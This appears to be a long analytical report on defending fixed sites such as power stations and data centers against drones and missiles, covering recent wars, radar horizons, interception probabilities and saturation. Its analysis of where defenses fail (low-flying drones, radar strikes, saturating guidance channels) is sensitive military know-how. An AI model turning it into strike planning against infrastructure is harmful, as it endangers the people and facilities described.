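# Air and missile defense of fixed sites: how well it works, what it costs, and whether it could protect AI data centers

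## The threats, the defenses and the wars that tested them

Air and missile defense means finding hostile drones, missiles and aircraft in flight and destroying or diverting them before they reach a target. For most of its history it dealt with fairly small numbers of expensive weapons. Since 2022 the more common problem has been large numbers of cheap ones aimed at fixed sites. A power station, refinery, air base or data center stays in one place for decades. A one-way attack drone, an unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target, costs tens of thousands of dollars.

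The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have produced far more evidence than existed five years ago about whether defenders can protect a fixed site from many cheap weapons, and what it costs. But most of the raw numbers come from governments at war, which have an incentive to skew them in their own favor.

### Three kinds of weapon

Most of the long-range weapons used in these wars belong to one of three families. The speeds, heights and warhead sizes below are round figures for common types. The flight times for ballistic missiles come from *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a study for JINSA, a Washington think tank that favors close U.S.-Israeli military ties.

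| Weapon | Speed | Height of flight | Warhead | Longest possible warning (flight time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone, propeller type | about 180 km/h | under 100 m to about 3 km | roughly 50 kg, up to 90 kg in some versions | about 5½ hours over 1,000 km |
| Cruise missile | 700–900 km/h | often under 100 m | commonly 400–500 kg | about 1¼ hours over 1,000 km |
| Ballistic missile, short or medium range | roughly 5,000–15,000 km/h | from about 50 km up to several hundred km | commonly 500 kg or more | 3–10 minutes from Iran to the nearer Gulf states, 12–15 minutes to Israel |

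Defenders usually have less warning than the weapon's full flight time. A low-flying drone or cruise missile stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is close, so a flight of several hours can leave only minutes of warning. A ballistic missile is easier to detect because satellites can pick up the heat of its launch and its arc carries it high, but it comes down so fast that few interceptors (missiles or drones fired to destroy an incoming weapon) can stop it.

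The standard one-way attack drone is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, as the Geran-2. Newer models have jet engines and fly several hundred kilometers an hour, which puts them between the first two rows of the table. On some nights, these jet models now make up most of the drones Russia launches. The Ukrainian air force counted 52 among 77 drones on 2 December 2026 and 51 among 71 on 4 December, as reported in Rannou's *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* (2026) and *At least 11 killed, 77 injured in Russian attacks across Ukraine* (2026).

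Attackers use drones, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in different proportions. In roughly the first month of the 2026 war, Cicurel counts about 3,770 Iranian drones, 1,560 ballistic missiles and only 28 cruise missiles. Russia uses all three, sometimes in one night, as it did before dawn on 17 October 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Overnight Attack Kills Civilians, Targets Energy Facilities Across Ukraine*. Cicurel also reports that Iran's drones hit more than twice as many times as its missiles, and takes this as a sign that drones are harder to stop. But Iran also launched more than twice as many drones as missiles, so the hit counts alone don't show that each drone was more likely to get through. Hit counts also don't measure damage. On 1 March, a single ballistic missile killed nine people in a residential area of Beit Shemesh, Israel.

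### One engagement, from detection to result

A radar, microphone, camera or patrolling aircraft has to detect a drone before anyone can shoot at it. Cicurel considers detection the most vulnerable part of the defenses in the Gulf. Iranian strikes damaged radars and communications at seven US military sites. One of the radars they hit, an early-warning system in Qatar, was worth about $1.1 billion.

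A single detection shows only where a drone was at one moment. To intercept it, operators need a track, a series of positions accurate enough to predict where the drone will be when an interceptor arrives. If the track is poor, crews either fire more rounds at each target or miss.

Then they have to identify it, and mistakes here can kill their own side's pilots. On 1 March 2026, during the heaviest Iranian fire of the war, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the loss to misidentification in a crowded sky. Nine months later, on 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. The US military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Defenders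 of a power station near an airport would face the same difficulty every day, because they would have to distinguish airliners from threats.

If the track is hostile, someone assigns a weapon to it, ideally one whose price and reach suit the threat. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses interceptor drones against cheap drones and saves its Patriot missiles for cruise and ballistic missiles, using software to merge radar, acoustic and optical data into one picture. In the Gulf, the best-placed battery may belong to a different country. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, opened a joint air defense cell in Qatar in January 2026 and placed its officers in partners' command centers. Cicurel still recommends assigning each shot to the best available system instead of the nearest national one, which suggests this was not yet routine in March.

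After firing, the crew checks whether the target is gone. The shot doctrine sets how many interceptors to fire and whether to check the result between shots. There is often time to fire at a slow drone, look and fire again, but a ballistic missile that lands three minutes after launch may leave time for only one attempt. The crew then has to launch its spare interceptor before it knows whether the first one hit. Even repeated attempts can fail. On 21 March, Israeli defenses tried several times to stop two Iranian ballistic missiles with large warheads, but both got through, hitting Dimona and Arad and injuring nearly 200 people.

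### Point defense and layered defense

Point defense means weapons placed to protect one site or a small area. Layered defense means several kinds of defense, at different ranges or heights, each with a chance to stop the same incoming weapon. A gun beside a refinery is both the refinery's point defense and the bottom layer of the country's layered defense. Five systems come up often in accounts of the recent wars.

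- Patriot, an American system that several Gulf states also own, covers the area around a base, port or city. Its PAC-3 interceptors are for ballistic missiles, and its GEM-T interceptors can also take on drones and cruise missiles.
- THAAD, also American, stops ballistic missiles higher up and farther out than Patriot can. It has no role against drones.
- Arrow is Israel's defense against long-range ballistic missiles: Arrow-3 meets them outside the atmosphere, Arrow-2 inside it.
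- David's Sling covers Israel's middle tier, and Israel has lately pushed it to engage ballistic missiles of longer range than its designers intended.
- Iron Dome is for short-range rockets. Israel has upgraded it to serve as a last line against ballistic missiles that get past the upper tiers.

Below these, defenders have been adding guns, guided rockets, interceptor drones and jamming, largely because of the Shahed.

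No country has enough upper-layer defenses to cover every site. Cicurel writes that Gulf states and US forces put Patriots around major bases and ports and kept a smaller number of THAAD batteries for the highest-value areas. A priority asset is a site that commanders have ranked high enough to receive scarce defenses before others. Other sites rely on whatever defenses happen to cover them. When Israel fires several interceptors from different tiers at one missile, it improves the odds of a hit but uses up every tier's stock faster.

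### Four ways to judge a defense

The leakage rate is the share of incoming weapons that get past the defense, and it depends heavily on what one counts. On the night of 4 December the Ukrainian air force recorded 71 Russian drones and reported 44 "downed or suppressed", where "suppressed" means thrown off course by jamming. That leaves 27 drones, a leakage rate of 38 percent. The same bulletin listed drone strikes at 12 locations. There may have been more than 12 hits, since one location can take several, but the share of drones that did real harm could still be well under 38 percent, because some of the 71 were decoys and some may have crashed.

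A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defense can engage in the time available. National totals can mislead, because saturation depends on how many weapons arrive at one place within a few minutes. CSIS recorded 867 drones and 339 missiles across the Gulf on 1 March, but Iran spread its attacks over more than a dozen countries. Cicurel argues that it therefore never kept up enough pressure on any one country to overpower its defenses consistently. An attacker interested in a single site would have no reason to spread its fire this way.

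Magazine depth is the number of interceptors a defender can fire before it must reload or runs out. A defense can keep its leakage rate low for three weeks and then stop almost nothing in the fourth because its interceptors are gone. The Gulf states and Israel were reportedly already warning in March that their stocks were nearing critical levels.

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. A defender who fires one $1 million interceptor at a $50,000 drone has a ratio of 20, and firing two makes it 40. A defender with a high ratio may struggle to keep up the spending in a long war, but the ratio leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. The Pentagon estimated that one strike on the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain did about $200 million in damage, which is the price of about 200 such interceptors.

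### The wars

Russia has bombarded Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and has attacked the power grid every winter, according to Naharnet's *Russian air attacks hit Ukrainian energy sites in 6 regions* (2026). The grid is therefore the longest-running test of fixed sites under this kind of attack. Ukraine's energy ministry counted 79 attacks on energy, oil and gas infrastructure in the last full week of November 2026, and more than 40 strikes on the energy sector in the first three days of December. The energy minister said the system was already working at the limit of its capacity, partly because of earlier damage. Damage accumulates when repair crews cannot keep pace, so even a small share of weapons getting past the defenses can wear a grid down over several winters.

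Ukraine strikes back at refineries, depots and air bases inside Russia. At the end of November Moscow said it had shot down 1,000 drones for the second night running, according to The Irish Times' *Russian attacks kill at least four in Ukraine* (2026). If that is roughly right, Ukraine was sending more than ten times as many drones in a night as Russia launched on either 2 or 4 December. We can't calculate the leakage rate without knowing how many drones Ukraine launched.

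Iran and Israel exchanged direct fire in April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025. In April, Iran attacked with both drones and missiles, and Jordan shot down some of the drones as they crossed its territory. Iran relied more on ballistic missiles in October and in the twelve-day war of June 2025. In all three exchanges, Israel benefited from its distance from Iran and from American help with interceptions.

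The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and at the Gulf states, which had far less warning. Before the first shot, the defenders had extra Patriot and THAAD batteries, two carrier groups and 200 fighter aircraft in the region. They also bombed Iran's launchers. Iran fired more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day and fewer than 30 a day in the second week. Cicurel reports interception rates of over 90 percent for these weeks, but the defenders achieved them while a powerful air force was attacking the launchers. Ukraine has had no comparable air force, and a site in some future war might not have one either.

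A ceasefire followed on 7 April (San Mateo Daily Journal timeline) or 8 April (Xinhua's *Timeline*, 2026); time zones probably explain the difference. The ceasefire never held completely. Iran fired at Israel again on 7 June and at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan a few days later, after new American strikes. In mid-June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final peace. On 8 July, after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz and a round of American strikes, President Trump declared the ceasefire "over". The United States bombed Iran for about two weeks and then abruptly stopped. Two days later, *Drones attack Iran's neighbours as Tehran appears to test Trump's latest pause* (Abdallah, Elwelly and Abouhassira, 2026) reported drone attacks on Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Iraq. The Saudis said they had shot down drones aimed at petroleum targets, and blamed Iran-backed militias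 in Iraq.

A second front also reopened in July. The Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that holds Yemen's capital, had mostly kept a truce with Saudi Arabia since 2022 until the two sides began trading strikes, according to ABC News' *Yemen at risk of getting dragged back into war* (2026). By early September the Houthis were launching dozens of missiles and drones at Saudi energy sites and had wounded at least 73 people, according to Ben Ari's *Yemen truce unravels as Houthis attack Saudi Arabia and ground fighting intensifies* (2026). On 29 November Saudi Arabia reported intercepting several ballistic missiles headed for Riyadh and other regions.

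In early December 2026 neither the Iran war nor the Saudi–Houthi war was over. Talks between the United States and Iran had stalled, a US naval blockade continued, and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in March. British maritime authorities logged six incidents involving tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December and classed five as attacks.

*Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Houthis threatened Al Faisaliah Tower, a landmark skyscraper in central Riyadh, on 5 December and that the tower was hit on 6 December. Earlier on 6 December, Saudi defenses had intercepted six drones flying toward Riyadh and the south of the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Coalition* (2026). The Saudi-led coalition reported no injuries at the tower and described the weapon only as a projectile, so it is unclear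 whether any battery fired at it. Turkey's foreign minister said the same day that his country was supporting Saudi Arabia's air defenses.

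## Finding and tracking drones and missiles in time

For anything that flies low, the curve of the Earth usually limits how early a ground radar can detect it.

### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, but the atmosphere bends them slightly downward, which gives radar a somewhat longer reach than the eye. With the usual allowance for that bending, the horizon is

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height),

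where both heights are in meters. For a radar on a 20 m mast and a drone at 50 m, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 7.07), or about 48 km. The table applies the same formula to other radars, always with the target at 50 m.

| Height of radar | Horizon | Drone at 180 km/h | Jet drone at 400 km/h | Cruise missile at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m (on a truck) | 38 km | 13 min | 6 min | 2½ min |
| 20 m (on a mast) | 48 km | 16 min | 7 min | 3 min |
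| 100 m (on a hill) | 70 km | 23 min | 11 min | 5 min |
| 9,000 m (on an aircraft) | 420 km | 2 h 20 min | 63 min | 28 min |

Because the horizon distance depends on the square roots of the radar's and target's heights, doubling the mast from 20 m to 40 m adds under 8 km, or about two and a half minutes of warning against a propeller drone. If the drone flew at 3,000 m instead of 50 m, it would cross the 20 m radar's horizon 244 km out, with 81 minutes still to fly. That is about five times as much warning as at 50 m.

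These are best cases, since hills, trees and buildings block the view further. The crew also has to build a track, identify the target and get permission before firing. If that takes 90 seconds, a cruise missile that appeared at 48 km is 25 km away by the time the crew can fire. Late detection also raises leakage, because it leaves time for fewer attempts to intercept.

In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil-processing plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and cut output by 5.7 million barrels a day. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the country's costly air defense network could neither detect nor stop the attack because it was designed for ballistic missiles arriving from high altitude.

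### Telling a drone from a bird or a car

A radar can miss a drone above the horizon if the drone's echo is too weak. Detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly a target reflects the radar's signal, so a drone that reflects a hundredth as much as a fighter jet is detectable at only about a third of the distance. For a small radar, that distance can be well short of the horizon.

The radar also receives echoes from everything else near the ground. Software removes most of them by discarding whatever moves too slowly to be an aircraft. The radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding from the shift in the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect). This filtering works well against jets, but a Shahed at 180 km/h is not much faster than a car on a highway. The radar also measures only the part of the drone's speed that points toward or away from the antenna,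 so a Shahed crossing at 80 degrees to the line of sight appears to move at about 31 km/h, a normal speed for a bird. Operators have to choose between a low speed threshold, which fills their screens with birds and traffic, and a higher one, which misses some drones.

Better processing helps, for example by detecting the flicker that a spinning propeller adds to the radar echo. Even so, Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, says in Breaking Defense's *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’* (2026) that the hard part is sensing and classifying drones in the short time after they come over the horizon, not killing them. The smallest drones are even harder to detect, and Cicurel reports that Iran has used some that fly too low even for radars built to find drones.

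### Microphones, cameras and airborne radars

Ukraine responded by using microphones to detect Shaheds, which have loud piston engines. Ground clutter doesn't interfere with microphones. The best-known Ukrainian network, Sky Fortress, began when two engineers put microphones and mobile phones on poles about two meters high. The sensors send sound to a central computer, which recognizes the engine, combines the reports into a track and sends it to mobile gun crews on tablets. In July 2024 General James Hecker, then the commander of US air forces in Europe, said that Ukraine had nearly 10,000 of these sensors and that each cost roughly $400 to $500.

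The 10,000 sensors cost $4–5 million in total, not counting software, communications and staff. CSIS puts a single Patriot interceptor at around $4 million. If the sensors were spread evenly over Ukraine's 600,000 square kilometers, they would be about 8 km apart, so a drone crossing the country would repeatedly pass within a few kilometers of one.

Sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km, and in that time a propeller drone flies 700 m and a jet drone more than 1.6 km. Software can correct for this delay if several microphones pick up the same drone, but wind and city noise shorten their range. The network is also of little use against ballistic missiles, and each sensor has much less time to detect the jet drones that Russia now uses in large numbers in many raids.

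Cameras, especially thermal ones, are good for the last step, telling whether a radar contact is a bird or a weapon. But cloud and fog block their view, and a camera with a narrow enough view to identify a drone at several kilometers needs another sensor to point it. That is one reason Ukraine merges its sensors' data in software. CSIS singles out Delta, a battle-management system that also lets operators assign weapons to targets.

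Putting a radar on an aircraft extends its horizon, as the bottom row of the table shows. Cicurel reports that the US Navy was sending at least five E-2D Hawkeyes toward the Middle East in March 2026, and describes them as better than the older E-3 Sentry at picking out small, slow, low targets. Australia sent an E-7A Wedgetail, another radar aircraft, to the United Arab Emirates. Such aircraft can move to cover a gap, but keeping one in the air around the clock takes several, and they can be attacked on the ground. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an Iranian missile and drone attack on 27 March damaged an E-3 on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Two weeks earlier, an attack on the same base had damaged five aerial refueling tankers.

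### Ballistic missiles

The horizon matters much less for ballistic missiles, since a missile at an altitude of 100 km is above the horizon of a ground radar 1,300 km away. But defenders have little time. A missile from Iran takes 12 to 15 minutes to reach Israel. If it took two minutes from launch to get a track good enough to fire on, a battery there would have 10 to 13 minutes left. In the nearer Gulf states, where the flight lasts 3 to 10 minutes, a battery would have one to eight minutes left.

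According to FPRI (2025), a US think tank, Iran switched to ballistic missiles for its October 2024 attack on Israel because its mixed attack in April had poor results, and the switch left Israel with less warning time.

With so little time, defenders depend on large radars that can track a missile from far away. Few of these radars exist, and Iran targeted them from the first day of the 2026 war.

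### Iran's strikes on the radars

Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) reports that by the end of October, the Associated Press had used satellite images to document more than 115 strikes on 26 sites in Iran's campaign against US bases. An earlier Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment, including radars, at US military sites. The two totals are compatible because the first counts strikes and the second counts objects.

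The AN/FPS-132 in Qatar is a fixed early-warning radar the size of a building, with three faces that together cover 360 degrees. Iran hit it on 28 February. Satellite images showed damage to at least one face, debris on the roof and runoff from firefighting, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had used a missile, but Ynet cites assessments that it was probably a drone. Ground photographs published in April seemed to show worse damage than the satellite images had, but The Aviationist (2026) cautions that they don't establish whether the radar still works. The Jerusalem Post calls the radar destroyed, which goes further than the public evidence. TWZ traces the usual price of $1.1 billion to the 2013 estimate for the entire sale to Qatar, which included other equipment and services.

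In Jordan, Iran destroyed an AN/TPY-2, the trailer-mounted radar that guides THAAD interceptors and can also supply data to Patriot batteries. TRT World reports that a US official confirmed the loss. Early accounts had described both known Iranian strikes on Jordan, on 28 February and 3 March, as intercepted, which is a good reason to treat first-day interception claims with caution.

TWZ puts the cost of an AN/TPY-2 at $250–300 million, The Jerusalem Post cites a CNN calculation of just under $500 million based on a US Missile Defense Agency budget, and ORF Middle East says the radar can cost more than $1 billion. Supply is a bigger problem than cost, because manufacturers have built only 16 for all customers and a new one takes years to deliver. Iran also attacked THAAD radar sites in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where the extent of the damage was still unclear in early March.

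Cicurel explains that cheap drones can reach radars like these because sensors built to watch high altitudes cannot reliably detect a low-flying Shahed. A radar that can follow a missile in space may therefore need other defenses to protect it from a drone. Armor is of limited use because any cover has to let the radar's signals through. TWZ cites Taiwan's early-warning radar at Leshan as a rare example of one with a rapid-fire gun beside it.

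Iran also attacked the links between sensors and batteries. On 28 February, a drone was filmed hitting a large dome in Bahrain. Later satellite images indicated that the domes there housed satellite communications terminals, not a radar as many observers had believed. The American air operations center in Qatar, which has run US air campaigns across the region, took a direct hit and was severely damaged, according to *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran* (Gordon, 2026).

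The attacks on sensors continued after the spring ceasefire and reached civilian equipment. On 11 June Kuwait reported damage to the radar and air traffic systems at its international airport, according to SpaceWar's *Kuwait says morning Iran strikes hit airport radar, caused injuries*. In November Iran said it had targeted a US radar in Bahrain. US Central Command denied that Iran had destroyed the radar and said it had intercepted two drones, according to CNA's *Iran targeted US radar system in Bahrain* (2026).

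### What the losses did to warning and interception

The Gulf radars also gave Israel early warning, so losing them could have shortened warning times in both regions, though by how much is uncertain. TWZ tried to trace reports that damaged US radars had delayed alerts in Israel but could not confirm them. Ships and other ground radars made up for part of the lost coverage.

Responsible Statecraft's *Iran wipes out US-Israeli radars & sensors, changing course of war* makes the boldest claim, that detection failures, more than a shortage of interceptors, explain why Iranian missiles got through to Israeli cities in late March. It cites reports of strikes on at least 10 US radar sites. It also argues that Israel would surely have used interceptors to defend Dimona, because nuclear facilities are nearby. The article adds that the Pentagon was moving parts of THAAD and Patriot systems from Asia,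 which looks more like repair than reinforcement.

The Dimona example is weak evidence for this. Israeli crews fired at those missiles several times, so they had detected them. Poor tracking might have caused the misses, but so might the ordinary limits of the interceptors. Cicurel attributes the mid-March increase in hits on Israel largely to cluster warheads, whose bomblets Israel sometimes chose not to shoot down.

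It is also unclear how many extra interceptors crews fired because their tracks were worse, and Cicurel gives no number. TRT World describes a more direct effect. Without the Jordanian radar, Patriot must take over from THAAD in stopping ballistic missiles there, and Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors were already scarce. The defender therefore loses a whole layer of defense, even if each Patriot crew fires no more interceptors at each missile than before. Washington treated sensors as urgent, approving an emergency sale of $8 billion in air and missile defense radars to Kuwait on 19 March.

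### Friendly aircraft in the same sky

Defenders who detect an aircraft can still shoot down a friendly one by mistake. This had already happened in Kuwait, where three American F-15Es went down at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely.

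That wording suggested a ground battery, but The EurAsian Times later relayed a report, citing three people, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three. Binnie reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that Iranian pilots said on state television in June that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American camp. Iranian state television has an obvious interest in that account, though the account fits CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft.

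If the F/A-18 account is right, a better ground radar alone would not have prevented the shootdown. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, and a correct answer marks a friend. A missing answer is much weaker evidence, because a transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Crews then have to rely on flight plans, agreed corridors, speed, height and sometimes their own eyes. This is harder when enemy jets are in the area, because crews can no longer assume that a fast, crewed aircraft is friendly. Waiting for certainty would protect friendly pilots, but it can mean never firing at a missile that is three minutes away.

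### What one site can detect for itself

A data center on flat ground might have a small radar on a 20 m mast, thermal cameras and a ring of microphones. The horizon would limit the radar's range against a low drone to 48 km, and the drone's weak echo might reduce that to 10 km. At 10 km, the staff would get a little over three minutes' warning of a propeller drone, 90 seconds of a jet drone and 40 seconds of a cruise missile. That is enough time to get people under cover and perhaps to fire a gun. The staff would have almost no chance of tracking a ballistic missile well enough to do anything about it.

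Any earlier information has to come from a national network: satellite warning of a missile launch, tracks of drones that are still an hour away, and the positions of friendly aircraft. The positions of friendly aircraft matter most if the site has weapons, because its own sensors could detect something approaching without identifying whose it was. Someone with authority over the airspace would also need to tell the site's operators when they may shoot.

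Local sensors are still worth having because the feed may fail during an attack, as Iran's strikes on communications show. A national network may also give no warning of a drone launched from nearby. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones launched inside Russia against several air bases, and Israel used drones and missiles launched at close range against Iranian air defenses. The site's own cameras and microphones might provide the only warning of such an attack.

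## How many weapons get through: kill probability, salvos and saturation

A crew that has a track on a target and permission to fire still has to hit it. A simple probability model gives a first estimate of how many weapons will get through.

### The basic formulas

Kill probability, written p, is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target. Suppose a crew fires n interceptors at a weapon, and whether one misses has no bearing on whether the others do. The weapon then gets through only if all n miss:

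chance that one weapon leaks = (1 − p)^n

For an attack of N weapons, it follows that

expected number of leakers = N × (1 − p)^n

chance that none leaks = (1 − (1 − p)^n)^N

Suppose 50 weapons are heading for a power station, and each interceptor defending it has a kill probability of 0.8. One interceptor misses 20 percent of the time, and two fired at the same weapon both miss 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

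| Shots at each weapon | Interceptors used | Chance that one weapon leaks | Expected leakers | Chance that none leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 10 | about 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 4% | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 150 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.16% | 0.08 | 92% |

Each extra round of shots destroys fewer weapons than the one before. The first 50 interceptors destroy 40 weapons on average, the next 50 destroy eight, and the third 50 destroy fewer than two.

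The expected number of leakers is an average, so individual attacks will vary. With two shots at each weapon, the chance that nothing gets through is 13 percent, and the chance that five or more weapons do is about 5 percent. A fuel depot might lose two tanks and keep working, while a power station with one irreplaceable control room could be put out of action by a single hit there. For a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50 weapons, each weapon's chance of leaking has to be no more than about 0.2 percent (1 − 0.9^(1/50)). Three shots at each weapon leave a 0.8 percent chance, so the crew needs four, or 200 interceptors in all. That is more than one Patriot battery can have ready to fire. CSIS's *Patriot* lists six to eight launchers in a typical battery and up to 12 of the newest PAC-3 interceptors on each launcher, for a maximum of 72 to 96.

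Stopping everything also gets harder as the attack grows. Two shots at each weapon give a 66 percent chance of stopping all of 10 weapons, but less than a 2 percent chance of stopping all of 100.

In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening (1999) built a model around these formulas to work out how good planned American missile defenses would have to be. He judged a defense by the chance that no warhead gets through, because his main concern was nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The official American target was 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack. Wilkening calculated that, against 20 warheads, this amounts to only a 67 percent chance of stopping them all.

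### How reliable is one interceptor?

A kill probability of 0.8 is at the low end of the 0.80 to 0.85 that designers expect, according to Wilkening. In June 2025, The Spectator estimated that a single Israeli interceptor succeeds about 85 to 90 percent of the time, based on the previous year's fighting. But kill probabilities in combat can be much lower. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's badly built missiles broke up and swerved as they came down, and Wilkening puts Patriot's kill probability against them at 0.09 to 0.25, possibly less. At 0.25, firing two interceptors at each of 50 weapons would let about 28 through.

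With two shots at each weapon, even a modest rise in each shot's kill probability, from 0.7 to 0.9, cuts the expected number of weapons that get through from 4.5 to 0.5.

An interceptor's kill probability also depends on the target, and can be high against one weapon and low against another. *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance* (2026), a paper on steering interceptors, relates the chance of a kill to how closely the interceptor passes its target, and lists the target type, the warhead and the guidance method among the factors that affect it. Some of Iran's medium-range missiles have warheads that can maneuver on the way down. Ralph Savelsberg, a missile-defense specialist at the Netherlands Defence Academy, explains in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) that interceptors then have to maneuver too, which can make them miss.

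Kill probability differs from the interception rate, which is the share of weapons that the defense stops. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* works through an estimate for Iran's October 2024 attack, in which 30 interceptors stopped 15 missiles. That is one missile stopped for every two interceptors, or 50 percent, but if the defenders fired two interceptors at each missile, they stopped every missile they aimed at. A kill probability of 0.8 would be consistent with that result, since pairs of such interceptors would stop 96 percent of their targets. Reported interception rates, which a later section compares, are therefore weak evidence of how well the interceptors perform unless one also knows the shot doctrine.

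### Who fires at what, and when

The table assumes that crews spread their shots evenly across the incoming weapons. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that this minimizes the expected number of weapons that get through when all the interceptors launch at once and all the threats are alike. Hong compared even spreading with random assignment, which is a fair approximation of several batteries firing without coordination. Random assignment sends four or five interceptors at some weapons and none at others. With 100 interceptors and 50 weapons, it lets about 10 through instead of 2. Cicurel's recommendation that the Gulf states assign each shot centrally follows the same logic.

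Crews can save even more by checking the result of a shot before firing again, which is called shoot-look-shoot. In our example, the crew fires 50 interceptors, sees that about 10 weapons have survived and fires 10 more. On average, two weapons get through, the same as if the crew had fired two interceptors at each weapon from the start, but this takes 60 interceptors instead of 100. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) gives a similar example with a kill probability of 0.9, in which checking cuts the average from 2 shots per weapon to 1.1 and leaves the chance of a kill at 99 percent.

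| Firing plan for each weapon | Average interceptors used against 50 | Expected leakers |
|---|---|---|
| Two at once | 100 | 2 |
| One, look, one | 60 | 2 |
| Three at once | 150 | 0.4 |
| Two, look, one | 102 | 0.4 |
| One, look, two | 70 | 0.4 |
| One, look, one, look, one | 62 | 0.4 |

The order of the salvos makes a large difference. Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (2025), prove that a crew with a fixed limit on shots per incoming weapon should never follow a larger salvo with a smaller one. A large final salvo uses few shots on average because most weapons have already been destroyed by then. They also found that the first look saves far more shots than the second, as in the table, and suggest that defenders invest in radar and command systems good enough to provide one look.

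The advice changes if the attack will outlast the stock of interceptors. The crew should then fire only one interceptor at a time at each weapon, because a second hit on the same weapon is wasted. Against 200 drones, 100 interceptors would destroy 80 on average if fired singly, but only 48 if fired in pairs.

Shoot-look-shoot depends on the crew being able to tell whether the first shot worked. Atkinson and Kress assume that crews always can. In a Patriot test around 2010, however, the system lost track of the target just after the first planned intercept, and the Army could not fully test the decision to fire again, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. If the crew in our example mistakenly judged that one in ten of the weapons that survived the first shot had been destroyed, expected leakers would rise from 2 to 2.8.

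Shoot-look-shoot also takes time, because the crew must wait to see whether the first shot hit while the weapon travels closer. One battery can therefore protect a smaller area. Wilkening notes that covering the continental United States would typically take four to nine interceptor sites with shoot-look-shoot, whereas one site could do it by firing everything at once. The extra sites would cancel out most of the savings in interceptors.

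If a crew has no time to check whether its first interceptor hit, it fires the spare even when one would have been enough. DOT&E reported that in another Patriot test, the first interceptor hit a ballistic missile and the second destroyed itself, as designed.

### Saturation

The calculation so far assumes the crew has time to fire at all 50 weapons. If the crew can engage only 40 before the rest arrive, an expected 1.6 of those 40 get through, along with all 10 of the others. This raises the expected number of leakers from 2 to 11.6. More interceptors in the launchers would not help, because the crew would have no time to fire them.

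Guidance is part of what limits how many weapons a defense can engage at once, because a radar can support only a certain number of engagements and each one occupies a guidance channel until it ends. CSIS explains that Patriot's older PAC-2 interceptors home in on the ground radar's signal reflected off the target, which occupies the radar until the last moment. PAC-3 interceptors carry their own radar for the final approach.

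A hypothetical battery with 10 channels, each busy for 30 seconds per engagement, can engage 40 attackers if they are within reach for two minutes. With 30 seconds less warning, it can engage only 30, and expected leakers rise from 11.6 to 21.2. A damaged early-warning radar can therefore let weapons through even when every launcher and interceptor works perfectly.

Crews reload Patriot launchers by crane, so in a raid lasting a few minutes a battery can fire only the interceptors already loaded. Most Patriot radars in service scan only part of the sky, so a site that could be attacked from any side needs more than one of them or a different kind of radar.

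Firing more interceptors at each weapon uses up capacity too. Wilkening considers four per target a reasonable maximum, because the system has to track every interceptor in flight and a later interceptor may mistake an earlier one for the target.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) generalizes this limit to defenders that can fight several rounds, such as reusable drones. Each round can have no more engagements than there are defenders or attackers, whichever is fewer. If 20 defenders face 50 attackers and succeed 80 percent of the time, about 34 attackers remain after one round, 18 after two and 4 after three. In this example, enough warning for a third round helps more than a few extra defenders would.

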